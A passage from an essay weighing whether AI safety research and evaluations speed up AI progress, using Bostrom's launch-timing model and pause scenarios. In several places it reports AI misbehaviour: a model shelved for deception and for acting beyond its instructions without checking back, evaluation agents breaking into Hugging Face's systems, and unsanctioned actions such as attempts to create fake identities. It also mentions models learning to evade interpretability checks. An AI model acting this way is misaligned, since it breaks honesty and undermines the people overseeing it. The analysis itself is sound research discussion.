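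For the longer term, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and keeping another, slower and more thorough, for the final inspection. He admits that both sets may rest on the same assumptions about how models store information. If so, a model that learned to evade the first set might also partly evade the second.

### Reliability and investment

Companies will pay for a model they can trust, and the money can fund a more capable one. Goodfire's growth shows that investors see a market here. Anthropic joined the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a $1.25 billion valuation, and presented the halved hallucination rate as one of the company's achievements. Balsam told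 The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire's contracts start at seven figures.

OpenAI later explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. A developer in that position may hold back a model until it knows what went wrong. If interpretability helps it find the cause sooner, the model comes out sooner because the safety delay is shorter.

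None of this proves that interpretability has increased total investment in AI, so the claim that it has sped up AI this way is still conjecture. Some of Goodfire's money might otherwise have gone to companies that build larger models, in which case investing in Goodfire could even have slowed AI progress.

### The dispute over the record

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues that interpretability has often improved models. His list of examples begins in 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a classifier that outperformed the best existing one. This case comes close to proving that interpretability improved a model, because the people who made the tool also used it to make the improvement. The list also includes H3 and Based, two designs that Potts traces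 to induction heads, and several improvements that he credits to the long study of attention and attention sinks.

Sceptics think interpretability research has so far done almost nothing to speed up AI. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* accepts that designers sometimes credit interpretability for an advance, but knows of no such advance that contributed to the best models of the day or lasted as models grew. The commenter adds that few advances of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and that a single success could matter a great deal.

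To some extent the two sides are counting different things, since Potts counts any model that improved and the sceptics count only leading ones. They also differ over what counts as interpretability. Models need a way to track word order, and Potts says careful study of the older methods led to better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. He calls this interpretability "in a broad sense". In their thread, the sceptics also include better handling of word order in a short list of lasting changes to neural networks, but they don't attribute it to interpretability.

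The narrower definition is more useful for someone deciding whether to do safety research. Engineers who want a better product will study word order whether or not anyone cares about safety, so the resulting progress is not spillover from a safety project. This definition excludes several of Potts's best examples but still includes induction heads. The publicly known results of that work are a few promising designs, including H3, Hyena and Based, none of which has been confirmed to be used in a leading model. This record may be a poor guide to the future because the field is becoming more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving problems directly. Such work may improve safety sooner, but it may also produce more that other engineers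 can use.

Potts is much less impressed by what interpretability has done for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to look inside the model. If Potts was right on both counts, interpretability had by then produced some spillover and very little safety gain. He still favours serious long-term investment in it because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

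Another commenter in the forum thread expects the imbalance to continue, because making models more capable is easier than making them safe and many more people work on capabilities. Someone replied that this doesn't necessarily follow, because one more way to improve a model adds little when there are already many, while a workable idea for a problem that nobody can solve may be worth a lot.

Dated design records from a leading developer would help settle the dispute more than a longer list of examples, because they would show whether an interpretability finding came before a change to a model and whether that change was kept in the released version. Developers have little reason to publish such records. McGrath says that Goodfire withholds some results for both commercial and safety reasons, so the public record may well omit the most important spillover.

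An experiment could help estimate how AI research would have gone without interpretability papers. A developer could set two groups of AI research agents the same task, such as improving a small model on a fixed budget, and give only one group the papers. The agents would have to come from models trained before the papers appeared, because otherwise both groups would already know the findings. If the group without the papers reached the same result a week later, the papers would have saved a week on that task. Repeating the comparison with larger models would show whether the advantage lasts, but estimating how many days sooner advanced AI would arrive because of the papers would require further assumptions.

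## Tracing how evaluations speed up AI

Developers can use a good evaluation to steer their work, and investors can use the results to decide where to put their money. But an evaluation measures what a model can do without explaining how, so engineers cannot take a design from it the way H3's makers did from the work on induction heads.

### Targets and training material

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could automate AI research. She asks it to make some slow training code run faster, and a program times the result. A developer could use the same task to compare two versions of its next model, keep the better one, change something and test again. Engineers call this hill-climbing. It works even if no model trains on the task, because the developer finds out sooner which changes help.

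A developer can also use an evaluation to train a model. Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt and a way to grade each attempt, preferably automatically, and the evaluator has already built both. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests an open-source model, it looks for a hosting company that retains none of the data. These precautions protect the tasks, but anyone can still copy their format.

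Evaluators' choice of what to test gives them some protection against speeding up AI. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her team starts with a story of how an AI could cause a catastrophe, works out what the AI would have to do, and builds tasks that resemble those steps. Many of the steps, such as paying criminals for the use of their servers, are things a developer doesn't want its product to do well. But automating AI research is both a danger that evaluators test for and the work that developers most want done.

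### Drawing out a model's full ability

A careless evaluator might declare a model harmless when it only lacked the right tools. METR therefore starts with a small practice set of tasks. Its staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. They fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set.

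Whatever helps a model do its best in a test might also help it in a product, but this is probably the weakest of the routes. Two of the scaffolds METR uses, Claude Code and Codex, are coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI, so in these cases the method passed from the product to the test. Barnes also told Filan that METR had expected the public to get far more out of GPT-4 than its testers had, and that this happened less than expected. The model got better mainly because OpenAI kept training it. GPT-4 was an early model, but if there were few powerful tricks to find, evaluators had few to pass on.

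### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known result is a graph, first published in March 2025, of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

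p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on two thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours. GPT-5 also couldn't replace a professional for two hours, because the tasks are tidier than most real work and the people METR timed had no more background than a new employee would.

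The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023. By May the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, and that no model met the standard on work requiring judgement. The horizon doubled about four times in little more than a year, from GPT-5's level to forty hours.

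### Whether the graph helps to cause the trend

In 2026 a researcher who had built one of METR's tasks argued that publishing this trend does more harm than good. The researcher asked whose decisions the graph had influenced. Safety researchers use it to plan their work, but its most widely read uses were outside safety research. A magazine article cited it as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, wrote in January 2026 that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, and they credited METR with tracking it. An OpenAI employee wrote, perhaps half-jokingly, that the world's stock markets depended on the graph.

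The researcher concluded that the graph helps companies and investors more than it helps the public, who can see for themselves roughly what AI can do. On this view, a measurement can speed up AI even if no developer tries to score well on it, because it makes investors more confident that the next model will be worth paying for.

The argument relies on a comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep to the schedule, so they invested enough to keep to it themselves. If AI companies treat METR's graph the same way, each will expect the others to double their horizons every few months and will spend enough to keep up.

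One commenter objected that the graph came out in March 2025 and could not have influenced the models released before then. METR's data go back to 2019, so the trend ran for about six years without the graph and did not need it to start, though the graph may have helped to sustain it. The same commenter thought AI progress was closer to a law of physics than to Moore's law, because ability rises predictably with the computation used. But someone has to decide to buy the computation, and a persuasive graph could affect that decision.

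Moore's law also had a practical use that METR's graph lacks. A chipmaker depends on other companies for its machines and materials, and they all used Moore's law as a shared timetable for when to be ready. AI developers do not need a time horizon to coordinate with their suppliers. They already watch each other's releases closely, so the graph probably adds little competitive pressure.

The comparison is stronger for funding, but the evidence is thin. Sequoia's article shows that investors read the graph and used it to explain their optimism. It doesn't show that the graph led them to invest more, and a firm that profits from new technology had many other reasons to back AI.

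The trend cannot show whether the graph sped up AI progress. Progress has become faster since METR published it, but AI also began to do much more of the research in that time. Even an important effect could be too small to see. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a speed-up of one week would make the horizon on any given date only about 4.5% longer, and METR's estimates are nowhere near precise enough to detect that.

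### What developers would know anyway

A public test speeds up a developer only to the extent that it is better than the tests the developer already has. In 2024 Barnes told Filan that she had seen little evidence of excellent benchmarks hidden inside AI companies. By 2026 at least one company could make its own when it needed to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

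A public test may therefore save OpenAI only the time it takes to write a private one. It does save some time, since the internal test was adapted from the public one, and smaller developers probably save more because they have fewer staff.

Another reply is that many dangerous abilities have little commercial value. A developer has no reason to train a model to score higher on a test of whether it can help someone spread a disease, because hardly any honest customer wants that help. This reply is weaker for general questions in biology and chemistry, since drug companies also want models that can answer them. It is also weak for cyberattacks, because defenders need the same skill as attackers to find the flaws they want to repair. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to selected defenders. The reply fails altogether for AI research.

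Public measurement can also help governments anticipate what AI will be able to do, which the critic of METR's graph considered the best argument against their own view. If officials learn that models will soon be able to do a month of unsupervised work, they have time to write rules beforehand. Sceptics answer that politicians pay little attention to test scores and respond only to something obvious, such as a serious accident. Some governments no longer rely on outsiders for their information. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online.

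The critic did not want METR to stop testing, and praised its work on monitorability, which measures how easily people can follow what a model is doing. A developer that optimizes for that test gets a model that is easier to supervise. It seems more useful to ask how optimizing for a test would change a model than whether the test might influence developers at all. Even if evaluators cannot stop companies from optimizing for their tests, they can choose which tests to offer.

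### When tests slow AI down

Developers sometimes hold a model back because of test results. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra after internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

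OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer, but the cause was an accident. AI agents working on a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

The clearest case came a month later, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. These results came from alignment tests, which examine what a model tends to do, rather than from dangerous-capability evaluations,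 which examine what it is able to do.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference.

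The delay to advanced AI was probably much shorter than "shelved" suggests. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model, so it kept most of the work. Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Customers therefore waited weeks for a better model, and OpenAI's researchers may have waited less, since a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

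A delay at one company may also not slow progress at the frontier of AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Jackson worries that rivals will take advantage of such delays, and argues that governments should decide whether a model is safe to release.

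Anyone estimating the spillover from evaluations has to subtract these delays. An evaluator whose test saves developers a week, and whose results later persuade them to wait two weeks, has slowed AI down. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of specific faults and could use the delay to work on them. A week spent that way probably lowers the risk by more than an ordinary week of safety research, so people now alive may gain from the delay even if they would also gain from a typical speed-up.

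### An evaluator who wants faster AI

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, is an exception to our assumption so far that evaluators would rather not speed up AI. Epoch studies trends in AI and builds tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In a January 2025 statement, summarised on Epoch AI's profile page *Jaime Sevilla*, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch held back.

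OpenAI had therefore paid for a test and received about 250 hard problems with worked answers. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch can check with the questions it held back, because a model that had memorised the others would do worse on these. But even a developer that doesn't train on the problems can use them to decide which version of a model is better at mathematics. FrontierMath measures a general skill with obvious uses, so the argument that developers have no interest in the ability being tested does not apply.

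In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose views on delayed cures came up earlier, to found Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces and tests covering everything people do at their jobs, so that AI developers could train models to do those jobs. Their stated aim was to fully automate the economy as soon as possible. Mechanize is not a safety project, so anything it adds to AI progress is not strictly spillover, but it shows how easily an evaluator's skills transfer to making AI more capable.

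The announcement angered many people who worry about AI risk. Sevilla responded that, on balance, he wanted AI to develop faster so that people could enjoy its benefits sooner. He said it could matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether rapid AI-driven growth came in ten years or twenty. He would not endanger his family, himself and the current generation for a small reduction in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term, and he thought it unfair of anyone to ask him to. He added that such a decision should not be his alone, and that his views were not those of Epoch as a whole.

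He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall at 15%, and worried more about a few people gaining too much power, or humanity gradually losing control, than about a violent takeover. His concern for the current generation leads to much the same conclusion as a person-affecting view, though his view isn't quite person-affecting because he gives extra weight to his own family.

Some of Sevilla's critics objected because donors concerned about AI risk had helped to fund Epoch, and might not have done so if they had known its director would come to favour faster progress. Sevilla replied that he had changed his mind as he learned more and had tried to be open about it, and that people who disagreed with him still found Epoch's work useful. Other critics argued that nobody can automate the whole economy without also helping developers to automate AI research, which would bring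 far more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them.

That second criticism depends on timing. Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until the 2040s, and on that schedule a little extra speed would leave plenty of time for safety work. Progress in 2026 has made that schedule much less plausible.

Sevilla's argument also has a gap. He sets the current generation against the long term, but if advanced AI kills everyone in ten years, his older relatives die too, so the risk counts against faster progress even on his own terms. His example sounds compelling because it involves a decade's difference, which at today's death rate means more than 600 million deaths. A mathematics test might bring advanced AI forward by days, if at all, and then both the lives saved and the added risk are far smaller.

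## Calculating whether a speed-up helps people now alive

Whether even a short speed-up helps or harms people now alive depends mainly on how fast they die while waiting for advanced AI and how fast safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper includes both rates in a model. He built it to find the best launch date, but we can also use it to calculate how moving the launch by a week would affect people now alive.

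### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching advanced AI immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person now alive would live another 40 years without it, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with advanced AI, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

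If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching offers (1 − x) × 1,400 years of expected life, and never launching offers 40. Launching is therefore better whenever x is below about 97%. If medicine achieved less, so that success gave people 60 remaining years instead of 1,400, launching would lengthen the average life only when x was below about 33%.

If a researcher's paper brings advanced AI forward by a week, then without the paper the launch would happen a week later and slightly more safely, with nearly everyone still alive to benefit from it. The researcher is therefore not choosing between 1,400 years and 40, so the fact that few people put the risk as high as 97% does not show that any speed-up must be good for the living.

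As with Bostrom's heart patient, knowing that surgery beats no surgery doesn't settle which day to have it.

### What a little waiting does

To study timing, Bostrom lets the launch happen after t years. People die at a constant rate h until then. After a successful launch they die at the much lower rate m1, which is 1/1400. Catastrophe risk starts at P0 and falls at the safety progress rate r, so that at time t it is P = P0 × e^(−rt). The average person's expected remaining life, in years, is

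E(t) = (1 − e^(−ht))/h + e^(−ht) × (1 − P)/m1

The first part counts the years people live before launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at launch, e^(−ht), by the chance of success and the 1,400 years that success brings.

If the launch is immediate, the first part of the formula is zero and the result is (1 − P0) × 1,400 years. If the launch never comes, the second part is zero and the result is 1/h, or 40 years. So the 97% result comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, whereas the value of a small speed-up depends on how steeply the formula's result changes with the launch date, measured at the date when the launch would otherwise happen.

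To find the slope, suppose that the launch moves slightly later. For each person still alive, three things change:

1. They get a little more ordinary life before the launch. This adds one year for each year of waiting.
2. Some of them die before the launch. They do so at rate h, and each loses an expected (1 − P)/m1 years, so this subtracts h(1 − P)/m1.
3. The launch becomes safer. The risk falls by rP a year, and each unit of risk is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds rP/m1.

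Adding these up, and multiplying by the share of people still alive, gives

E′(t) = e^(−ht) × [m1 − h(1 − P) + rP]/m1

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign depends on what is inside them. If it is positive, people gain from a slightly later launch. If it is negative, they gain from a slightly earlier one. Rearranging, a small speed-up helps the living when

P < (h − m1)/(h + r)

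The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The test is derived here from Bostrom's model, and he uses the same slope to find the best launch date. The test agrees with his result. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is 8.1 months. The break-even risk in that case is 18.6%, and a risk of 20% takes about eight months to fall that far.

P in the test is the risk on the day of the launch, which may be well below the risk of launching today. If launching now would carry a 30% risk, and safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, launching in five years would carry a risk of about 18%. Bostrom also points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20% and expects half of humanity to die if that happens should set P at 10%.

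### The break-even risk

The table gives the break-even risk for three speeds of safety progress. The first column of results uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, and the second uses the world's actual death rate of about 0.75%.

| Waiting a year cuts the risk by | Break-even risk if 2.5% of people die each year | Break-even risk if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
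| 50% | 3% | 1% |

The percentages in the left column are yearly cuts in the remaining risk, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18% after a year. The formula uses a continuous rate, which Bostrom calculates as r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the yearly cut. A g of 10% gives an r of 0.105, and a g of 50% gives 0.693.

Faster safety progress makes a speed-up harder to justify because each lost week would have achieved more. But the best wait can still be shorter when progress is faster, because the work is finished sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year.

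The break-even risk depends little on how long people would live after a successful launch. If they would live 2,800 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk in the middle row of Bostrom's column rises only from 18.6% to 18.9%, and endless life would raise it only to about 19.2%. Someone who dies the day before the launch loses the same long life as someone the launch kills, so lengthening that life increases both losses together. Bostrom notes that making the later years happier as well as longer has a similarly limited effect. Someone who thinks the benefits of advanced AI are astronomically large may therefore have no more reason to welcome a one-week speed-up than someone who expects them to be only very good.

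A much smaller benefit from success does lower the break-even risk. If success gave people 60 more years of life, the break-even risk in the same case would fall to about 6%, because people who live until the launch would have less to gain from it.

The economist Charles Jones also found that longer lives change the answer more than greater wealth does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long people should run an AI that raises their consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a person's annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and in his model they should stop when it reaches ten. If the value of extra wealth falls slowly as people get richer, they should run the AI for forty years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls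 faster, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they shouldn't start in either case. But when AI also lowers death rates, Jones finds that even cautious people can accept large risks, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. This supports Bostrom's focus on medicine. We can't use it to judge whether a week matters, because in the simple version of Jones's model the risk depends on how long people use the AI and doesn't fall while they wait. He also counts a population that continues forever, so his model isn't strictly person-affecting.

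### Two death rates

The figures in the table's two columns differ by a factor of two or three, and for many plausible guesses about risk they lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the launch carries a 10% risk and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year. The speed-up then helps at the higher death rate, where the break-even risk is 19%, but does harm at the lower one, where it is 6%.

Bostrom's 2.5% is one divided by 40. If 2.5% of a group died every year regardless of age, its members would have 40 years left on average, which is about right for people alive today. But at that rate, 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the coming year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population.

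The actual rate is so low because about half the people alive are under thirty or so, and few of them will die soon. It can't stay that low for these same people. If they went on dying at 0.75% a year, they would have 133 years left on average instead of 40. So the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, and must eventually climb well past 2.5%. (The rate for the whole world rises more slowly because births keep adding young people to it.)

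The right death rate to use depends on the decision. If the alternative is never to launch, people lose all the years they would have gained, however far off their deaths are, so the average rate over a lifetime is a fair summary. If the alternative is to launch a week later, only those who die in that week miss out, so the test needs the death rate h at the time of launch. With that value, the formula holds even if h changes from year to year.

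For a launch within the next few years, the right figure is close to 0.75%. For a launch several decades from now, it could be 2.5% or more. Many leading developers expect advanced AI soon, and if they are right, the second column of the table is the better guide. People who expect advanced AI soonest often feel the most urgency about the lives it could save, but the death rate of people now alive is lowest at an early launch.

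The choice also greatly affects how long it is worth waiting. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's results is 8.1 months. With a death rate of 0.75% in the same formula, it is about eleven years. This overstates the difference, because people's death rate would rise as they aged over those eleven years. But it still suggests that the waits in his simplest timing results are too short for a world in which advanced AI could arrive soon.

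A defender of the higher rate could say that people face dangers besides ageing and disease while they wait. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of advanced AI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by provoking a war. If this gave each person an extra 1% chance of dying each year until a successful launch ended the danger, the death rate would rise from 0.75% to 1.75%, and the break-even risk in the middle row would rise from 6% to about 14%. However, a launch might not end such dangers, and it might also create new ones.

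If doctors learned to slow ageing before advanced AI arrived, however, fewer people would die while waiting, so a speed-up would be worth less to people now alive. If the death rate before launch fell to 1 in 1,400, the break-even risk would be zero, because advanced AI could not extend lives any further. Bostrom adds that people could change their plans before such treatments were in use. If they were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could delay the launch for decades and still expect to be alive for it.

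### One week

The size of these effects can be illustrated with a group of 100,000 people and a launch that happens one week earlier, when the risk is 10% and falls by 10% each year.

| Effect on 100,000 people | If 2.5% die each year | If 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved because the launch comes before they would have died | 43.3 | 13.0 |
| Lives lost because the launch is riskier | 20.3 | 20.3 |
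| Ordinary life given up, counted in whole lives | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Net lives saved | 21.6 | −8.7 |

At the higher death rate, about 48 of the 100,000 die in a week. Launching a week earlier would save them only if the launch succeeded, which it does nine times in ten, so it would save 43.3 people on average. Losing a week of safety work adds about 0.02 percentage points to the risk, or about 20 more deaths. The third line counts the week of pre-launch life that everybody gives up, which totals 100,000 weeks, or roughly one and a half lives of 1,400 years.

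The speed-up is then worth as much to the living as a direct cut in catastrophe risk of about 0.022 percentage points, which in a world of 8.2 billion people is equivalent to saving about 1.8 million lives. At the lower death rate, only about 14 of the 100,000 die in a week, and the earlier launch saves 13 of them. With the other two lines unchanged, the speed-up is as bad for the living as a rise in risk of about 0.009 percentage points, which is equivalent to losing roughly 700,000 lives.

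So the sign flips, even though the AI, the safety research and the ethical view are the same. For this level of risk and this pace of safety work, it flips at a death rate of about 1.25% a year. The death rate among people alive today will reach that level as they age, but probably not within the next few years.

We can look up the death rate, but nobody knows how fast safety work is lowering the risk. It may be more useful to ask how fast it would have to lower the risk for the lost week to matter. If the launch carries a 10% risk and 0.75% of people die each year, a speed-up harms the living if safety work would have cut the risk by more than about 6% a year. At the higher death rate, the threshold is about 20% a year. Someone who thinks the field is making real progress could easily believe that safety work cuts the risk by more than 6% a year but doubt that it cuts it by more than 20%.

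The calculation also assumes that a week's speed-up loses a full week of safety progress. The loss may be smaller if safety researchers are waiting for better models to study, or rely on AI to do much of their work, because getting better models sooner would also bring some of the safety work forward. But other safety work would still take as long, since governments take months to pass laws and people need time to read results and argue about them. A speed-up would leave less time for that work.

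The model also favours speed because it counts everyone still alive at a successful launch as saved, with no wait for treatments to reach them.

### Before and after advanced AI exists

So far we have treated safety progress as steady. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once developers had built advanced AI but not yet deployed it. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will work on advanced ones. Once an advanced system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, change how it behaves, and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the time before launch into the years until advanced AI exists and a deliberate pause before deployment.

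In one of his scenarios, the first phase lasts five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year. During the pause, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 3.6 months of the pause therefore reduce the risk by 30%, compared with 23% over the five years before the pause.

This is why it can make sense to hurry first and wait afterwards. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If nobody can shorten the five-year first phase, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to pause for 9.4 months at the end of it. If people could shorten it as much as they liked, the best plan would be to skip it entirely and pause for 1.3 years. The hurried launch would come about four and a half years sooner, but its risk would be about 10.5% instead of 9.4%. These results also allow for better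 lives after launch, and for some discounting and risk aversion. At a starting risk of 95%, the best plan is to complete the full first phase and then pause for another five years.

The figures for each phase are guesses, because nobody has yet had such a system to study. The phases are also not independent, since how much researchers learn during the pause depends on the tools they bring to it. If they have no reliable way to interpret a model's reasoning, access to the real system may not help much. Interpretability research in the first phase could make rapid progress possible in the second, so skipping the first phase might lose far more than the 5% a year in the scenario.

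The effect of spillover from a safety project depends on how developers use the week it saves. If they keep the pause the same length and launch a week sooner, they lose a week of slow, first-phase safety work before a launch that the pause has already made safer. The break-even test still applies, with r set to the first-phase rate and P to the risk after the pause.

Developers might instead launch on the original date and pause for a week longer. Nobody would die waiting for the extra week, because the launch would not be delayed. If the risk is 10% and first-phase work reduces it at a rate of 10% a year, a week of that work lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points, while a week at the start of the pause lowers it by 0.23. Replacing a week of first-phase work with a week of pause is therefore a clear gain for people now alive, whatever the death rate. This is the best argument that spillover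 could be good for them. It holds even if they are not in a hurry, but only if the developer would spend the saved week on safety.

### How long rivals would let anyone wait

A developer can reasonably pause only while no rival is about to launch first. Bostrom expects the easiest pause to be one in which the leader takes extra precautions until a competitor catches up. He thinks this pause has fewer side effects than a government-imposed one, and it ends by itself. But he notes that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

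Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives similar figures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So a company acting alone might have time for the first, most productive part of Bostrom's pause, but probably not for the year that follows. All the American companies acting together might manage most of that year.

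To see how this affects the value of a speed-up, we can return to the case where 0.75% of people die each year and safety work before the pause cuts the risk by 10% a year. The break-even risk in that case is 6%. Suppose the risk is 10% when advanced AI first exists and then falls at the rates in Bostrom's scenario.

| Length of the pause | Risk at launch | Does a one-week speed-up before the pause help the living? |
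|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No |
| 14 days | 9.5% | No |
| 90 days | 7.4% | No |
| 1 year | 5.7% | Yes, slightly |
| 1.3 years | 5.2% | Yes |

With these figures, a pause has to last most of a year before the spillover benefits people now alive. At a death rate of 2.5%, the speed-up would help in every row, because every risk in the table is below 19%. The inputs are so uncertain that the exact threshold means little. We can be more confident that the case for hurrying towards a pause weakens as the pause that competition allows gets shorter.

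Competition can also turn a small spillover into a much larger harm. Suppose a published finding helps the followers but not the leader, and the leader responds by shortening a three-month pause by a week. The lost week would have reduced the risk by about 0.17 percentage points, which is about twenty times the net harm of the one-week speed-up in the earlier example at the actual death rate. A finding that helped only the leader would have the opposite effect, provided the leader used its longer lead to wait. Anyone estimating a project's spillover therefore has to consider whom it helps as well as how many days it saves.

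### Amodei's waiting period

A law could impose the same pause on every company it covers, so that none would lose ground to another by waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes rules of this kind for American developers. He opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, but he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to proceed safely. One proposed rule would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

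The wait is less restrictive than the pause in Bostrom's model. It stops a new AI model from helping to build its successor, but it doesn't stop the company from selling the new model to the public or require anyone to spend the time on safety. A wait would also follow each big advance, so researchers would spend most of the waits on models that are not yet the dangerous one. Still, if they used the time well, they could examine each new model before it helped build the next one.

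If such a wait came just before a launch, and safety work went as fast as Bostrom supposes, it would help people now alive far more than it harmed them. Sixty days would lower a 10% risk to about 8.2%, while about 0.12% of people would die in that time at the actual death rate, or 0.41% at Bostrom's. If safety work went no faster than before, cutting the remaining risk by 10% a year, the wait would lower the risk by only about 0.17 percentage points. It would then help slightly at the lower death rate and do harm at the higher one. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether having the new model speeds up safety research.

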